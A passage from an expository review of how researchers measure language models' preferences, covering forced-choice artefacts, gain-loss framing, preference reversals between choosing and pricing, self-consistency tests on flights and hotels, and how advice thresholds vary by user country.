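Swapping the order of the options can remove an artefact without limiting what the model can answer. Other controls, such as forbidding "neither" or preventing the model from reasoning, make the answers easier to analyse but can create the result.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the unequal values that GPT-4o seemed to place on lives in different countries depended on forcing it to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both directions, and averaged its ratings over three repetitions. On a four-point scale, it had to favour one country at least slightly, and its average ratings formed a ranking. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

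Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose A or B and derived exchange rates from fitted curves. Khan and colleagues instead averaged ratings on a scale, a difference they acknowledge in a footnote, so their study is not an exact replication. They showed that a ranking of countries can disappear when a neutral answer is available, but they did not re-estimate the exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life.

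The neutral answers are also ambiguous. GPT-4o may value the lives equally and favour a country only when it has to, or it may choose the midpoint because it learned in training not to rank nationalities. Asking about unequal numbers of lives would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that values lives equally should prefer saving ten people in one country to saving one in another, while a model that avoids ranking countries might still answer "no preference". Forced choices still matter for some uses, since an assistant that helps to allocate scarce medicine can't always decline to choose.

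A prompt can describe different outcomes from those the researcher has in mind, even without any change of wording. Mazeika and colleagues presented each option as an observation and asked which implied state of the world the model preferred. When a critic questioned this format, Mazeika replied that the question was meant to be about the implied states, and that the utilities changed little when the prompt specified that the people would otherwise die. The critic responded that news of an American saved from malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and could signal an outbreak. A model might therefore prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing an American life less. Specifying that the person would otherwise die doesn't remove this implication.

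Mazeika also acknowledged that letting the models reason brings the exchange rates much closer to one. He compared the quick and reasoned answers to fast and slow thinking in people. He accepted that the models have no single utility function but maintained that they still have utilities in a meaningful sense. He may be right, but an exchange rate that depends on whether the model reasons first isn't stable. Anyone reporting such a rate should state whether the model reasoned before answering.

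Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias either. When Buchanan and Foster let four models explain their reasoning first, position bias increased in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log odds, or from about 4.5 to 14 percentage points of return. Measured risk aversion also changed, falling from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama and rising from 0.0079 to 0.0097 in Gemma 2. Buchanan and Foster therefore limit their claims to a model's default preference before it reasons.

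Khan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated hiring task. They created pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as long-term and short-term orientation, and asked five models which letter they preferred. Requiring a rationale before the rating had an effect size of 0.77 for this pair, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking the models to rate each letter separately had an effect of at most 0.17 for any pair.

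The ratings also changed when the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as interchangeable, but a hiring manager and a career coach could reasonably want different things from a letter. They also reversed the order of the answers to 180 opinion questions, a change that is more clearly irrelevant. This often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

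### Gains and losses

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman showed that people tend to choose a programme that will save 200 of 600 people for certain when the description mentions the 200 lives saved, but tend to prefer a gamble when the description mentions the 400 deaths.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models on four scenarios of this kind, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The safe option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. In some runs, the model could first read some of seven cards with information about the options, such as their cost and timing, up to a limit of two, three or four cards. The table gives the percentage of safe choices without cards and the gap between the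 two wordings in percentage points.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 66 |

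All six models were much less likely to choose the safe option under loss wording. The cards usually narrowed the gap, but GPT-4o mini's was larger with four cards than with none. Most of the information on the cards counted against the gamble, so after reading them the models could reasonably choose the safe option more often under either wording. But the cards did not justify treating the two wordings differently, as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini still did.

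One can still argue that the two descriptions aren't equivalent. "200 people are saved for certain" leaves open whether others survive too, and "400 people will die for certain" leaves open whether more will die. On that reading, there is a reason to prefer the safe option more under gain wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 models and found that the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

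In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give different advice when a choice is described in terms of gains or losses. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 or 80%) or the chance of not getting it, and seven models had to answer yes, no or "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o mini. Only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no, and the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

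Almost all the other changes were towards no. Under loss wording, "uncertain" became no in 1,301 cases and yes became "uncertain" in 681, together 92% of the changes. The advice therefore still depended on the wording when models could give a neutral answer. The neutral option replaced the single threshold between no and yes with two, one on each side of "uncertain", and loss wording tended to move answers across both, towards no. If Zhang and colleagues had allowed only yes or no, some of these changes would have disappeared and others would have become reversals.

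Three of the models also answered the conversational version of each prompt three times. Answers to the two wordings differed much more often than repeated answers to the same wording, so random variation doesn't explain the effect. Standardising how the prompts expressed the probability reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is a better remedy than forcing a choice because it doesn't limit the models' answers or reasoning.

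In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of changes, which they regard as preserving the facts. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" could become "a contested idea raising an open debate". Decisions flipped in 28.6% of cases on average. For the three small open models in their main tests, descriptions that emphasised particular values had the largest effect. These flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 21.5% for plain paraphrases of the same scenarios. More vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases.

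Hwang and colleagues slanted these descriptions towards the option that the model had originally rejected. Their figures therefore measure the effect of deliberate slanting on a model's choice, which is likely to be larger than the effect of an ordinary user's rewording. It is also doubtful that calling an idea "contested" instead of "harmful" preserves the facts. The paraphrases are better evidence against description invariance, because they had no intended slant and still changed about one decision in five.

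### The status quo

When giving policy advice, models seem to favour the status quo. According to Anthropocene Magazine, Seth Wynes and colleagues (2026) gave at least six models dilemmas in which cutting emissions conflicted with another goal, such as protecting a threatened species. They varied which option was the status quo, asking in one version whether to introduce a policy that would reduce emissions but harm the species, and in another whether to repeal such a policy. The models were on average 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the status quo, whether or not it was good for the climate.

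If we treat this figure as odds of 7.5 to 1, the bias is about 2.0 in log odds, which would move a threshold by about 1,000 dollars when β is 0.002. Part of the bias may be reasonable, since repealing a policy takes effort and an existing policy has a record to examine. Wynes and colleagues accept that a preference for the status quo can be useful and don't recommend removing it entirely. A researcher could estimate the unreasonable part by stating in the prompt that the change would take no effort or money and that both policies have equally good evidence behind them.

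### Averaging over wordings

Researchers often can't tell which wording is best, so they may use several and average the results. They can estimate how much this helps with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and other psychologists developed from the 1960s. They divide the variation in a set of measurements among its sources, then estimate how well an average would generalize to other conditions of the same kind.

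Suppose a researcher measures how strongly a model favours each of many offers, or items, under different wordings. Differences between the items, averaged over wordings, have a variance of 40. Another 40 comes from wordings that favour some items over others. The residual variance, which includes random sampling, is 20. With w wordings and r answers to each, the generalizability coefficient is

40 / (40 + 40/w + 20/(wr))

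One answer under one wording gives a coefficient of 0.40. Ten answers under the same wording raise it only to 0.49, because repetition reduces only the residual variance, and even unlimited repetition would not take it above 0.50. One answer under each of ten wordings requires the same number of calls but gives 0.87. The 500 answers behind each of Cedro and colleagues' prices all came from one wording, so the prices are much less reliable than one would expect from 500 answers.

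This coefficient measures how well the averages distinguish between items. A tendency to say Yes to everything cancels out of such comparisons but still shifts every threshold. If the thresholds themselves matter, the general difference between wordings must also count as error, which adds its variance divided by w to the denominator. If that variance is 30, the coefficient falls from 0.49 to 0.36 for ten answers under one wording, and from 0.87 to 0.82 for ten wordings. Averaging also doesn't correct a bias that all the wordings share, such as one caused by always listing No first.

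A high coefficient means that another set of similar wordings would give nearly the same results. It doesn't mean that the model has a single underlying value that each wording measures with some error. Suppose half of all wordings give a threshold of 10 dollars for an hour's wait and the other half give 30. An average over many wordings will reliably be close to 20, although no wording gives 20.

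GPT-4o mini chose the safe option over the gamble 83% of the time under gain wording and 23% of the time under loss wording. The average of 53% makes the model look almost indifferent, but it had a clear preference under each wording.

A model that always picks A also averages 50% over the two orders. It is more plausible to call this indifference, because an option's position gives no reason to choose it, whereas gain and loss wording draw attention to different consequences. A researcher could test both cases by slightly improving one option. A small improvement should decide an indifferent model's choice in either order. Under loss wording, GPT-4o mini would probably need a much better safe option to stop choosing the gamble. For a user whose prompt mentions losses, the threshold under loss wording is therefore a better guide to the advice than the average.

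## Choosing, pricing and matching as different measures

A researcher can describe an offer in the same words but give the assistant a different task. For example, the assistant can advise a user whether to wait an hour for 15 dollars, or it can name the lowest payment the user should accept for waiting. Procedure invariance requires both tasks to reveal the same preference. An assistant could satisfy description invariance by giving the same advice under every paraphrase, and still violate procedure invariance by naming a minimum payment that contradicts that advice.

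In a choice task, the respondent picks one of the options. In a pricing task, they give a monetary value for a single option, such as the lowest price at which they would sell it. In a matching task, they fill in the amount that makes two options equally good, such as the payment that would make a two-hour wait as good as a one-hour wait that pays 20 dollars.

An advice threshold is in dollars, but researchers infer it from the model's choices rather than asking the model to name a price. If procedure invariance held, a price ladder and a direct question would give the same figure apart from noise, and researchers could skip the ladder. The models that advised on the water tax gave very different figures under the two methods, and psychologists found a similar disagreement in people more than fifty years ago.

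### Preference reversals in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are:

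Safer: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95

Riskier: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. On average, they priced the safer bets 7 cents below expected value and the riskier ones $3.56 above it. For this pair, those averages would mean prices of about $3.88 for the safer bet and $7.50 for the riskier one.

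No utility function fits a student who chooses the safer bet and then prices it at $3.88 and the riskier bet at $7.50. Each bet is as good to the student as its price, so the student should have chosen the riskier one.

The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but put a higher price on the riskier one 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, was rare.

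Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether careless mistakes could explain this. In their model, each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it in either task. If p is the chance that someone truly prefers the safer bet, the data determine p(1 − p), which can't be more than 0.25. The paper's three experiments gave values between 0.270 and 0.315, so no value of p fits. The nearest possible value, p = 0.5, would make both kinds of reversal equally common, but in the first experiment the two kinds made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

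Reversals were less common in the second experiment, where students named the highest price they would pay. Some reversals with buying prices are consistent with expected utility theory. Someone who pays $3 for a bet and then wins $16 is only $13 better off, so the outcomes are not the ones they compared when choosing. This explanation doesn't apply to selling prices, which produced more reversals.

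The third experiment involved real money and only 14 students. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter used a roulette wheel to generate a counteroffer and bought the bet for that amount if it was at least the student's price. Students could only lose by asking for more than the bet was worth to them, which might prevent a good sale, or for less, which might cause a bad one. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records a student who chose the safer bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, exchange it for the safer bet he prefers, buy that back for 400 and start again with 150 points of profit. The researchers interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this money pump, and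 two refused.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals survived their changes to the method. Collins and James (2015) note that a later experiment did reduce reversals, and they attribute reversals to a combination of the response format and randomness in choice. Randomness may well contribute, but it can't explain why reversals in one direction are so much more common.

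### How the task changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment contained 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. Students chose the safer bet more often when the riskier one had the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82), but this made no difference to their prices. A larger win on the riskier bet raised its price relative to the safer one but had no effect on choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

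Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed a more general account in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. A simple version for the pair above, ignoring the losses, is

value = a × ln(amount to win) + b × ln(chance of winning)

where a and b are the weights. The riskier bet pays four times as much and wins a third as often, so its advantage is a ln 4 − b ln 3, or about 1.39a − 1.10b. If both weights are 1 when people set prices, the riskier bet is ahead by 0.29. If b rises to 1.5 when they choose, the safer bet is ahead by 0.26. The preference reverses although nothing about the bets has changed.

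Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, later concluded that the main cause is a failure of procedure invariance, especially the overpricing of bets with a small chance of a large win, and that intransitive preferences are not an adequate explanation. They argue that payoffs count for more in pricing because a price is also a sum of money. Adding a sure $5 as a third option shows how the two explanations differ. A student who prefers the $5 to either bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one, has a consistent ranking but has overpriced the riskier bet at $7.50. If the student instead prefers the riskier bet to the $5, the $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one, the choices form a cycle.

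The effect also occurs outside gambles. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people compared options that differed in two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when choosing than when matching or stating a monetary equivalent. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give this attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. If an assistant showed the same effect and treated time as the user's main concern, its advice threshold for an hour's wait would be higher than the minimum payment it named.

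Preferences can reverse between tasks even if utilities stay the same. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found data that contradicted contingent weighting. In some conditions, they could explain attractiveness ratings by adding a gamble's subjective probability and utility, and prices by multiplying them, with the same two scales in both tasks. Suppose that subjective probability equals the stated chance and that a win of x dollars has a utility of x/20. Adding gives 1.19 for the safer bet (0.99 + 0.20) and 1.13 for the riskier one (0.33 + 0.80). Multiplying gives 0.198 and 0.264, so the order reverses. If this account is right, a researcher with independent evidence of the rule for each task can recover one stable utility from both.

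### Orderly valuations with an arbitrary level

Even within one format, consistent answers can share an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran six experiments in which an irrelevant number, sometimes taken from a participant's social security number, strongly influenced the first value participants placed on a familiar product or a simple experience. Their later valuations were orderly relative to the first. They were higher for better products and differed appropriately with quantity. Experience with the product did not reduce the effect, and market forces did not necessarily reduce it either.

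Suppose each buyer's highest price for a bottle of wine is $10 plus 20 cents times the last two digits of their social security number. If those digits are evenly spread, 75% of people will buy at $15, 50% at $20 and 25% at $25. The demand curve is smooth and slopes downwards, as it should. Each buyer may also pay exactly 50% more for a better bottle. But each buyer would have had a different highest price if their digits had been different, so the curve doesn't measure how much anyone values wine.

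The same could happen with an advice threshold. An assistant might advise waiting an hour for 10 dollars or more if the prompt mentions a 5-dollar parking ticket, and for 30 dollars or more if it mentions a 60-dollar dinner. With either prompt, its answers could follow a steep logistic curve and its threshold could double for a two-hour wait. It would pass tests of scope and income, because those tests compare thresholds obtained with the same irrelevant number in the prompt. A researcher would have to vary that number to find the problem.

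MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes people's preferences as malleable until a first decision and largely fixed afterwards. A language model that receives each question in a separate call has no earlier decision to be consistent with, so this mechanism can't explain orderly answers across calls. But every call repeats the numbers in the prompt, and these can shift all the answers together. If a researcher asks about several payments in one conversation, the first answer can also influence the rest.

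### Models that choose one gamble and price the other higher

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for preference reversals. It used 28 pairs of gambles, in which one gamble was more likely to win and the other paid more. In separate calls, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. Each model answered every question ten times in each combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, the lowest and the highest. Eight further pairs, in which one gamble was plainly better, brought the total to 25,920 calls.

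Let q be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and r the chance that a randomly drawn price for it is higher than a randomly drawn price for the riskier one, with ties split evenly. The chance that a choice and a pair of prices disagree is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The table gives average rates, in per cent, for the main prompt format.

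| Result | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9 | 25.4 |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| All inconsistencies | 48.4 | 30.7 |

The models favoured the safer gamble considerably more when choosing than when pricing, as the students had. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the average of q − r, which is 29.4 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest. Guessing could produce a rate near 48.4%, because two coin flips disagree half the time, but it would produce both kinds of inconsistency equally often.

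The experimenter also reported the lowest possible rate of disagreement between choices and prices, across all ways of pairing them. This minimum is the absolute difference between q and r, and it averaged 34.2% and 27.1%. These figures are somewhat too high because, with ten answers per question, q and r can differ by chance. If both were truly 50%, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 16 points. Random gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average of q − r, so that average is better evidence of a systematic effect.

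The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general. All four were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting; Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The cause is unclear because a provider's reasoning setting can change several things at once. The models also wrote about ten times as much visible text on average at the highest settings, although Gemini improved without writing more.

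The largest gambles paid between about $10 and $33, and the experimenter describes the accompanying paper as unfinished. A more basic limitation is that the models gave their choices and prices in separate calls. The students who reversed each contradicted themselves, whereas a model might reason cautiously in one call and calculate expected values in another, and be coherent within each. Asking for the choice and the prices in one conversation would test this. The models may also have learned the human pattern from published research, and testing less familiar kinds of gamble could help rule that out. Whatever its cause, the contradiction matters to anyone who uses a model both to recommend options and to price them.

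### One utility for two kinds of question

The results on gambles don't show whether the disagreements come from handling probabilities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found similar disagreements about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, which involved no probabilities. They were interested in software that asks a language model how much a user would pay for various items, estimates a utility function from the answers and then picks an item. This works as intended only if one utility function can reproduce the answers.

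Each prompt described a user's priorities, such as keeping a trip short. In the pricing task, the model had to give the highest price the user would pay for an item. The matching task presented two offers with listed prices, and the model had to say how much the second offer's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

The self-consistency hypothesis is that every item x has a fixed dollar value U(x), and that an offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p. The average answer to the pricing question should then be U(x). For an offer of x at price p and an offer of y at price q, the average matching answer should be

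[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose two flights have the same listed price, and the model says the user would pay at most 300 dollars for one and 360 for the other. The better flight's fare could then rise by 60 dollars before the user became indifferent. If the model gives 25 dollars when asked directly for that increase, the discrepancy is 25 − 60 = −35 dollars. Ford and colleagues ran this format test on 48 pairs of offers. They also ran a path test, which compares a direct answer with the sum of smaller steps. If offer B is 20 dollars better than A, and C is 30 dollars better than B, then C should be 50 dollars better than A.

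A third test fits one value per item to all the answers at once and measures the typical error that remains. For the two flights, the best-fitting values are about 311.67 and 348.33 dollars, a difference of 36.67 dollars. Each of the three answers is then off by 11.67 dollars. This typical error is only a third of the 35-dollar discrepancy because the fit spreads the disagreement across the answers.

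Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times. The table gives the best fit's average error in dollars and the results of the format test. A discrepancy counts if it exceeds sampling error, and a reversal means the two kinds of question clearly favour different offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) | Discrepancies, of 48 | Reversals, of 48 |
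|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.9 | 38.3 | 109.2 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7 | 47.5 | 104.0 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.6 | 51.7 | 105.7 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.9 | 73.9 | 127.6 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 142.3 | 198.0 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 18.4 | 65.3 | 247.2 | 20 | 1 |

The errors were 2% to 6% of listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Part of this difference comes from the design. The hotel fits had only 3 values to adjust for 23 questions, while the flight fits had 19 values for 38 questions and could absorb more of the disagreement. The hotels also covered extreme ranges, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices from $100 to $1,000.

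Three descriptions of a user in each of three domains gave nine combinations to test. After a correction for multiple testing, five models failed in all nine and Qwen failed in four. Qwen had the largest error for hotels, though, so its fewer failures don't make it the most consistent model. Its answers varied more between calls, which makes a real discrepancy harder to distinguish from chance. For a user who mainly wanted low rent, Qwen's $67 error could have been sampling noise, but Gemini's $48 error could not.

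Reversals were much rarer than discrepancies. GPT-5.5 gave significantly different amounts in 40 pairs but clearly favoured different offers in only one. Software that only has to pick the better of two offers is therefore less likely to go wrong than software that relies on how much better it is.

The path test gave more mixed results, with significant discrepancies in 6% of comparisons for Qwen and 69% for Claude. In an additional test, the researchers divided four changes in travel time or floor area into finer steps. With 16 steps instead of 2, Claude's average discrepancy rose from 5.7% to 17.1% of the listed price, and GPT-OSS's from 8.3% to 36.2%. One possible reason is that models give a round sum for even a tiny improvement. If a larger apartment is worth $80 more in a single comparison, but each of 16 small increases in area is worth $10, the steps add up to $160. Four cases are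 too few to show whether this happens in general, but the result is a reason not to add up local exchange rates.

### What the assumption about money contributes

Ford and colleagues let each item have any value, but they assume that utility is linear in money, so a dollar matters equally at every price. This assumption lets them convert a pair of highest prices into an expected matching answer. Without it, a model with one stable utility could fail the format test.

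Suppose that paying p dollars lowers a traveller's utility by p + p²/1,000 units, so each extra dollar reduces it slightly more than the last. If she would pay at most 300 dollars for one flight and 360 for another, their utilities are 390 and 489.6. If both flights cost 100 dollars, the better one's fare could rise by about 78 dollars before she became indifferent between them. The test would compare this with the 60-dollar difference between her maximum prices and count the extra 18 dollars as a discrepancy, although a single utility function explains all her answers. This curvature would matter most for the hotels, because their listed prices covered the widest range relative to their average. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes tight budgets and effects of wealth.

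Some reversals would be harder to explain in this way. If two flights have the same listed price and the cost of paying doesn't depend on the flight, anyone who dislikes paying more should prefer the flight with the higher maximum price. A matching answer that clearly favours the other flight would contradict every utility of this form, whatever its curvature.

A rejection means that no single utility, linear in money, reproduces the average answers to these questions. It doesn't show which kind of question produced answers closer to what the user wants, and passing the test wouldn't show that either answer was right. A rejection also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody asked people the same questions. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the disagreement might come from the wording rather than the task.

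They also didn't compare the dollar amounts with the Yes or No answers that advice thresholds are based on. To value the hour in the waiting room, a researcher could estimate a threshold from a price ladder, ask for the lowest acceptable payment, and ask for the payment that would make the hour as good as a shorter paid wait, using several wordings of each question. If the three tasks gave clearly different values even after averaging over wordings, the ladder would still be the best guide to the assistant's Yes or No advice, but not to the payment it would name in a negotiation.

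## Whose preferences and beliefs the advice expresses

Even if an assistant valued an hour's wait at 20 dollars however it was asked, it would still be unclear whose valuation this was. Someone who turns down 15 dollars for an hour of their own time reveals something about their own preferences, but an assistant decides about someone else's time and money. The 20 dollars could reflect the model's own ranking of the outcomes, its estimate of what this user wants, its estimate of what people usually accept, or a norm about what a good adviser recommends.

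### Four readings of one threshold

A researcher can separate these readings by adding facts that each matter under only one of them. Suppose the prompt says that the user would wait an hour for 12 dollars, that most patients at this clinic accept 8, and that the company running the assistant never accepts less than 15 on a client's behalf. The threshold should be 12 dollars if the assistant follows the user's wishes, 8 if it predicts the usual choice, and 15 if it applies the company's rule. If the threshold stays at 20, the model may be following its own ranking, or it may have ignored the new information.

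A threshold of 13 dollars would be harder to interpret, because several mixtures of the three figures could produce it. Changing one figure at a time works better. If raising the user's stated minimum from 12 to 16 dollars raises the threshold by 3, her statement has a weight of 0.75 under this prompt. Some of that increase could be anchoring, so the researcher should also vary an irrelevant figure, such as the price of the user's lunch.

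The model's own ranking is the hardest to isolate, because it may include concern for the user. A model that cared about users would also lower its threshold for someone who enjoys waiting rooms. A cleaner test would keep everything about the user fixed and change something that affects only the model, such as how many tedious messages it must write if it accepts the delay. Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious than when it was creative. But an aversion to tedious work is weak evidence of how a model values a user's hour. The preference may also belong to a character the model is playing, since *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports personas whose preferences are the opposite of the default assistant's.

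Telling the model that it is an adviser, as in the water-tax study, makes its own ranking less relevant but leaves the other three readings open. It also doesn't ensure that the model adapts its advice to the person. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave models choices between earlier and later rewards. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to a person's identity or location.

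Even advice that always suits the user doesn't show that the model shares her preferences. Kops and Tsakas (2026) prove this in *Choice via AI* for an assistant that may misinterpret the list of options. Suppose the assistant picks clinic B from a short list and clinic A from a longer list that includes everything on the short one. If lengthening a list never makes it overlook an option it had considered, it was still considering B when it picked A, so it must prefer A to B. Without a switch like this, the researcher learns nothing about the ranking. An assistant that recommends A every time may rank A highest, or it may not recognise the others as clinics. A user who prefers A gets the right advice in both cases, but if A closes and the assistant has to choose between B and C, its advice may no longer suit her.

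### An hour's wait in 193 countries

The study by He and colleagues is a good test case because they changed only the user's country and the size of the offer. The table gives the thresholds in US dollars, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
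| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 15.4 |

Every model had its highest average in Europe, and all except Mistral had their lowest in Africa. GLM's European average was almost six times its African one, and the true ratio may be larger because the offers started at 1 dollar. Mistral's European average was only 12% higher than its African one.

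The most troubling explanation is that the models value an hour of an African user's life less than an hour of a European's. They could also be adjusting for local wages, or predicting what people in each country would accept. He and colleagues compared the thresholds with national statistics. Mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation between countries for DeepSeek and GLM, but only 24% to 39% for the other three models. A survey-based score for national patience accounted for at most 30% for any model.

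All three explanations predict the link with income, so the link doesn't show which one is right. People in richer countries earn more per hour and probably hold out for more money, and a model that valued them more highly would produce the same pattern.

Lost pay can't be the whole explanation, because the user has no other commitments that day. But economists often value travel time as a share of wages even when nobody loses pay. He and colleagues cite estimates of about 25% of the after-tax wage, and about 50% in low- and middle-income countries. At those rates, an hour would be worth 5 dollars to someone who earns 20 dollars an hour after tax in a rich country, and 1 dollar to someone who earns 2 dollars in a poor one. An assistant that had learned this rule would recommend very different payments for these two people without treating either person's time as less important.

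Local prices also matter because all the offers were in US dollars. If a dollar bought three times as much in Africa as in Europe, DeepSeek's African average of 2.3 dollars would buy slightly more than its European average of 6.6. The payment was a partial refund of the appointment fee, but in some countries 20 dollars may be more than the whole fee, which could make the offer seem implausible.

Differences in economic output per person, even adjusted for local prices, don't fully explain why thresholds differ between countries. For DeepSeek and GLM, every South American country with data had a lower threshold than its output per person predicted, while most countries in Oceania had a higher one. These deviations could come from unequal valuation, or from poor estimates of local wages or of what people there accept.

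A better test would describe users in Kenya and Norway who have the same wage and face the same prices. If the gap disappeared, it came from beliefs about wages or prices. If it remained, the researcher could add that both users would accept 10 dollars to wait, so the model would not have to predict what typical residents would accept. A gap that remained after both changes would be good evidence of unequal valuation, or of a rule that ties advice to nationality. The researcher could also ask the model directly what a typical resident would accept and compare its answers with the thresholds.

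This test is worth running only on a model whose answers are stable enough. GPT-5.4 Mini's thresholds were almost the same across continents under the original wording but clearly different under both paraphrases, so no single account of how it values people in different countries fits all three wordings.

### Model answers as evidence about people

If a model's answer is an estimate of what people choose, it can be useful evidence about people even if the model has no preferences of its own. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) use a model this way to study how people value features of a life such as income, longevity and working conditions. They gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. For several of these features, the model's valuations were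 similar to those of the human sample. GPT-5.4's choice also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without understanding individuals any better than people do. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority. A model that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time. It only has to identify which life is more popular, which it could have learned to do from the human writing in its training data.

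GPT-5.4 has no income or lifespan of the kind in the stories, which suggests that it is predicting what people would choose. However, a model that had acquired its own ranking from human writing could give the same answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues don't have to decide between these explanations, because they propose using model responses to complement other ways of studying human preferences, which only requires the answers to match what people choose.

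An adviser needs more than this, because in the example, recommending the popular life to everyone would be wrong for 30% of people. A good match among Americans also doesn't show that a model can predict what people in 193 countries would accept for an hour's wait. Checking that would require making people in those countries the same offer.

### How far to follow a stated preference

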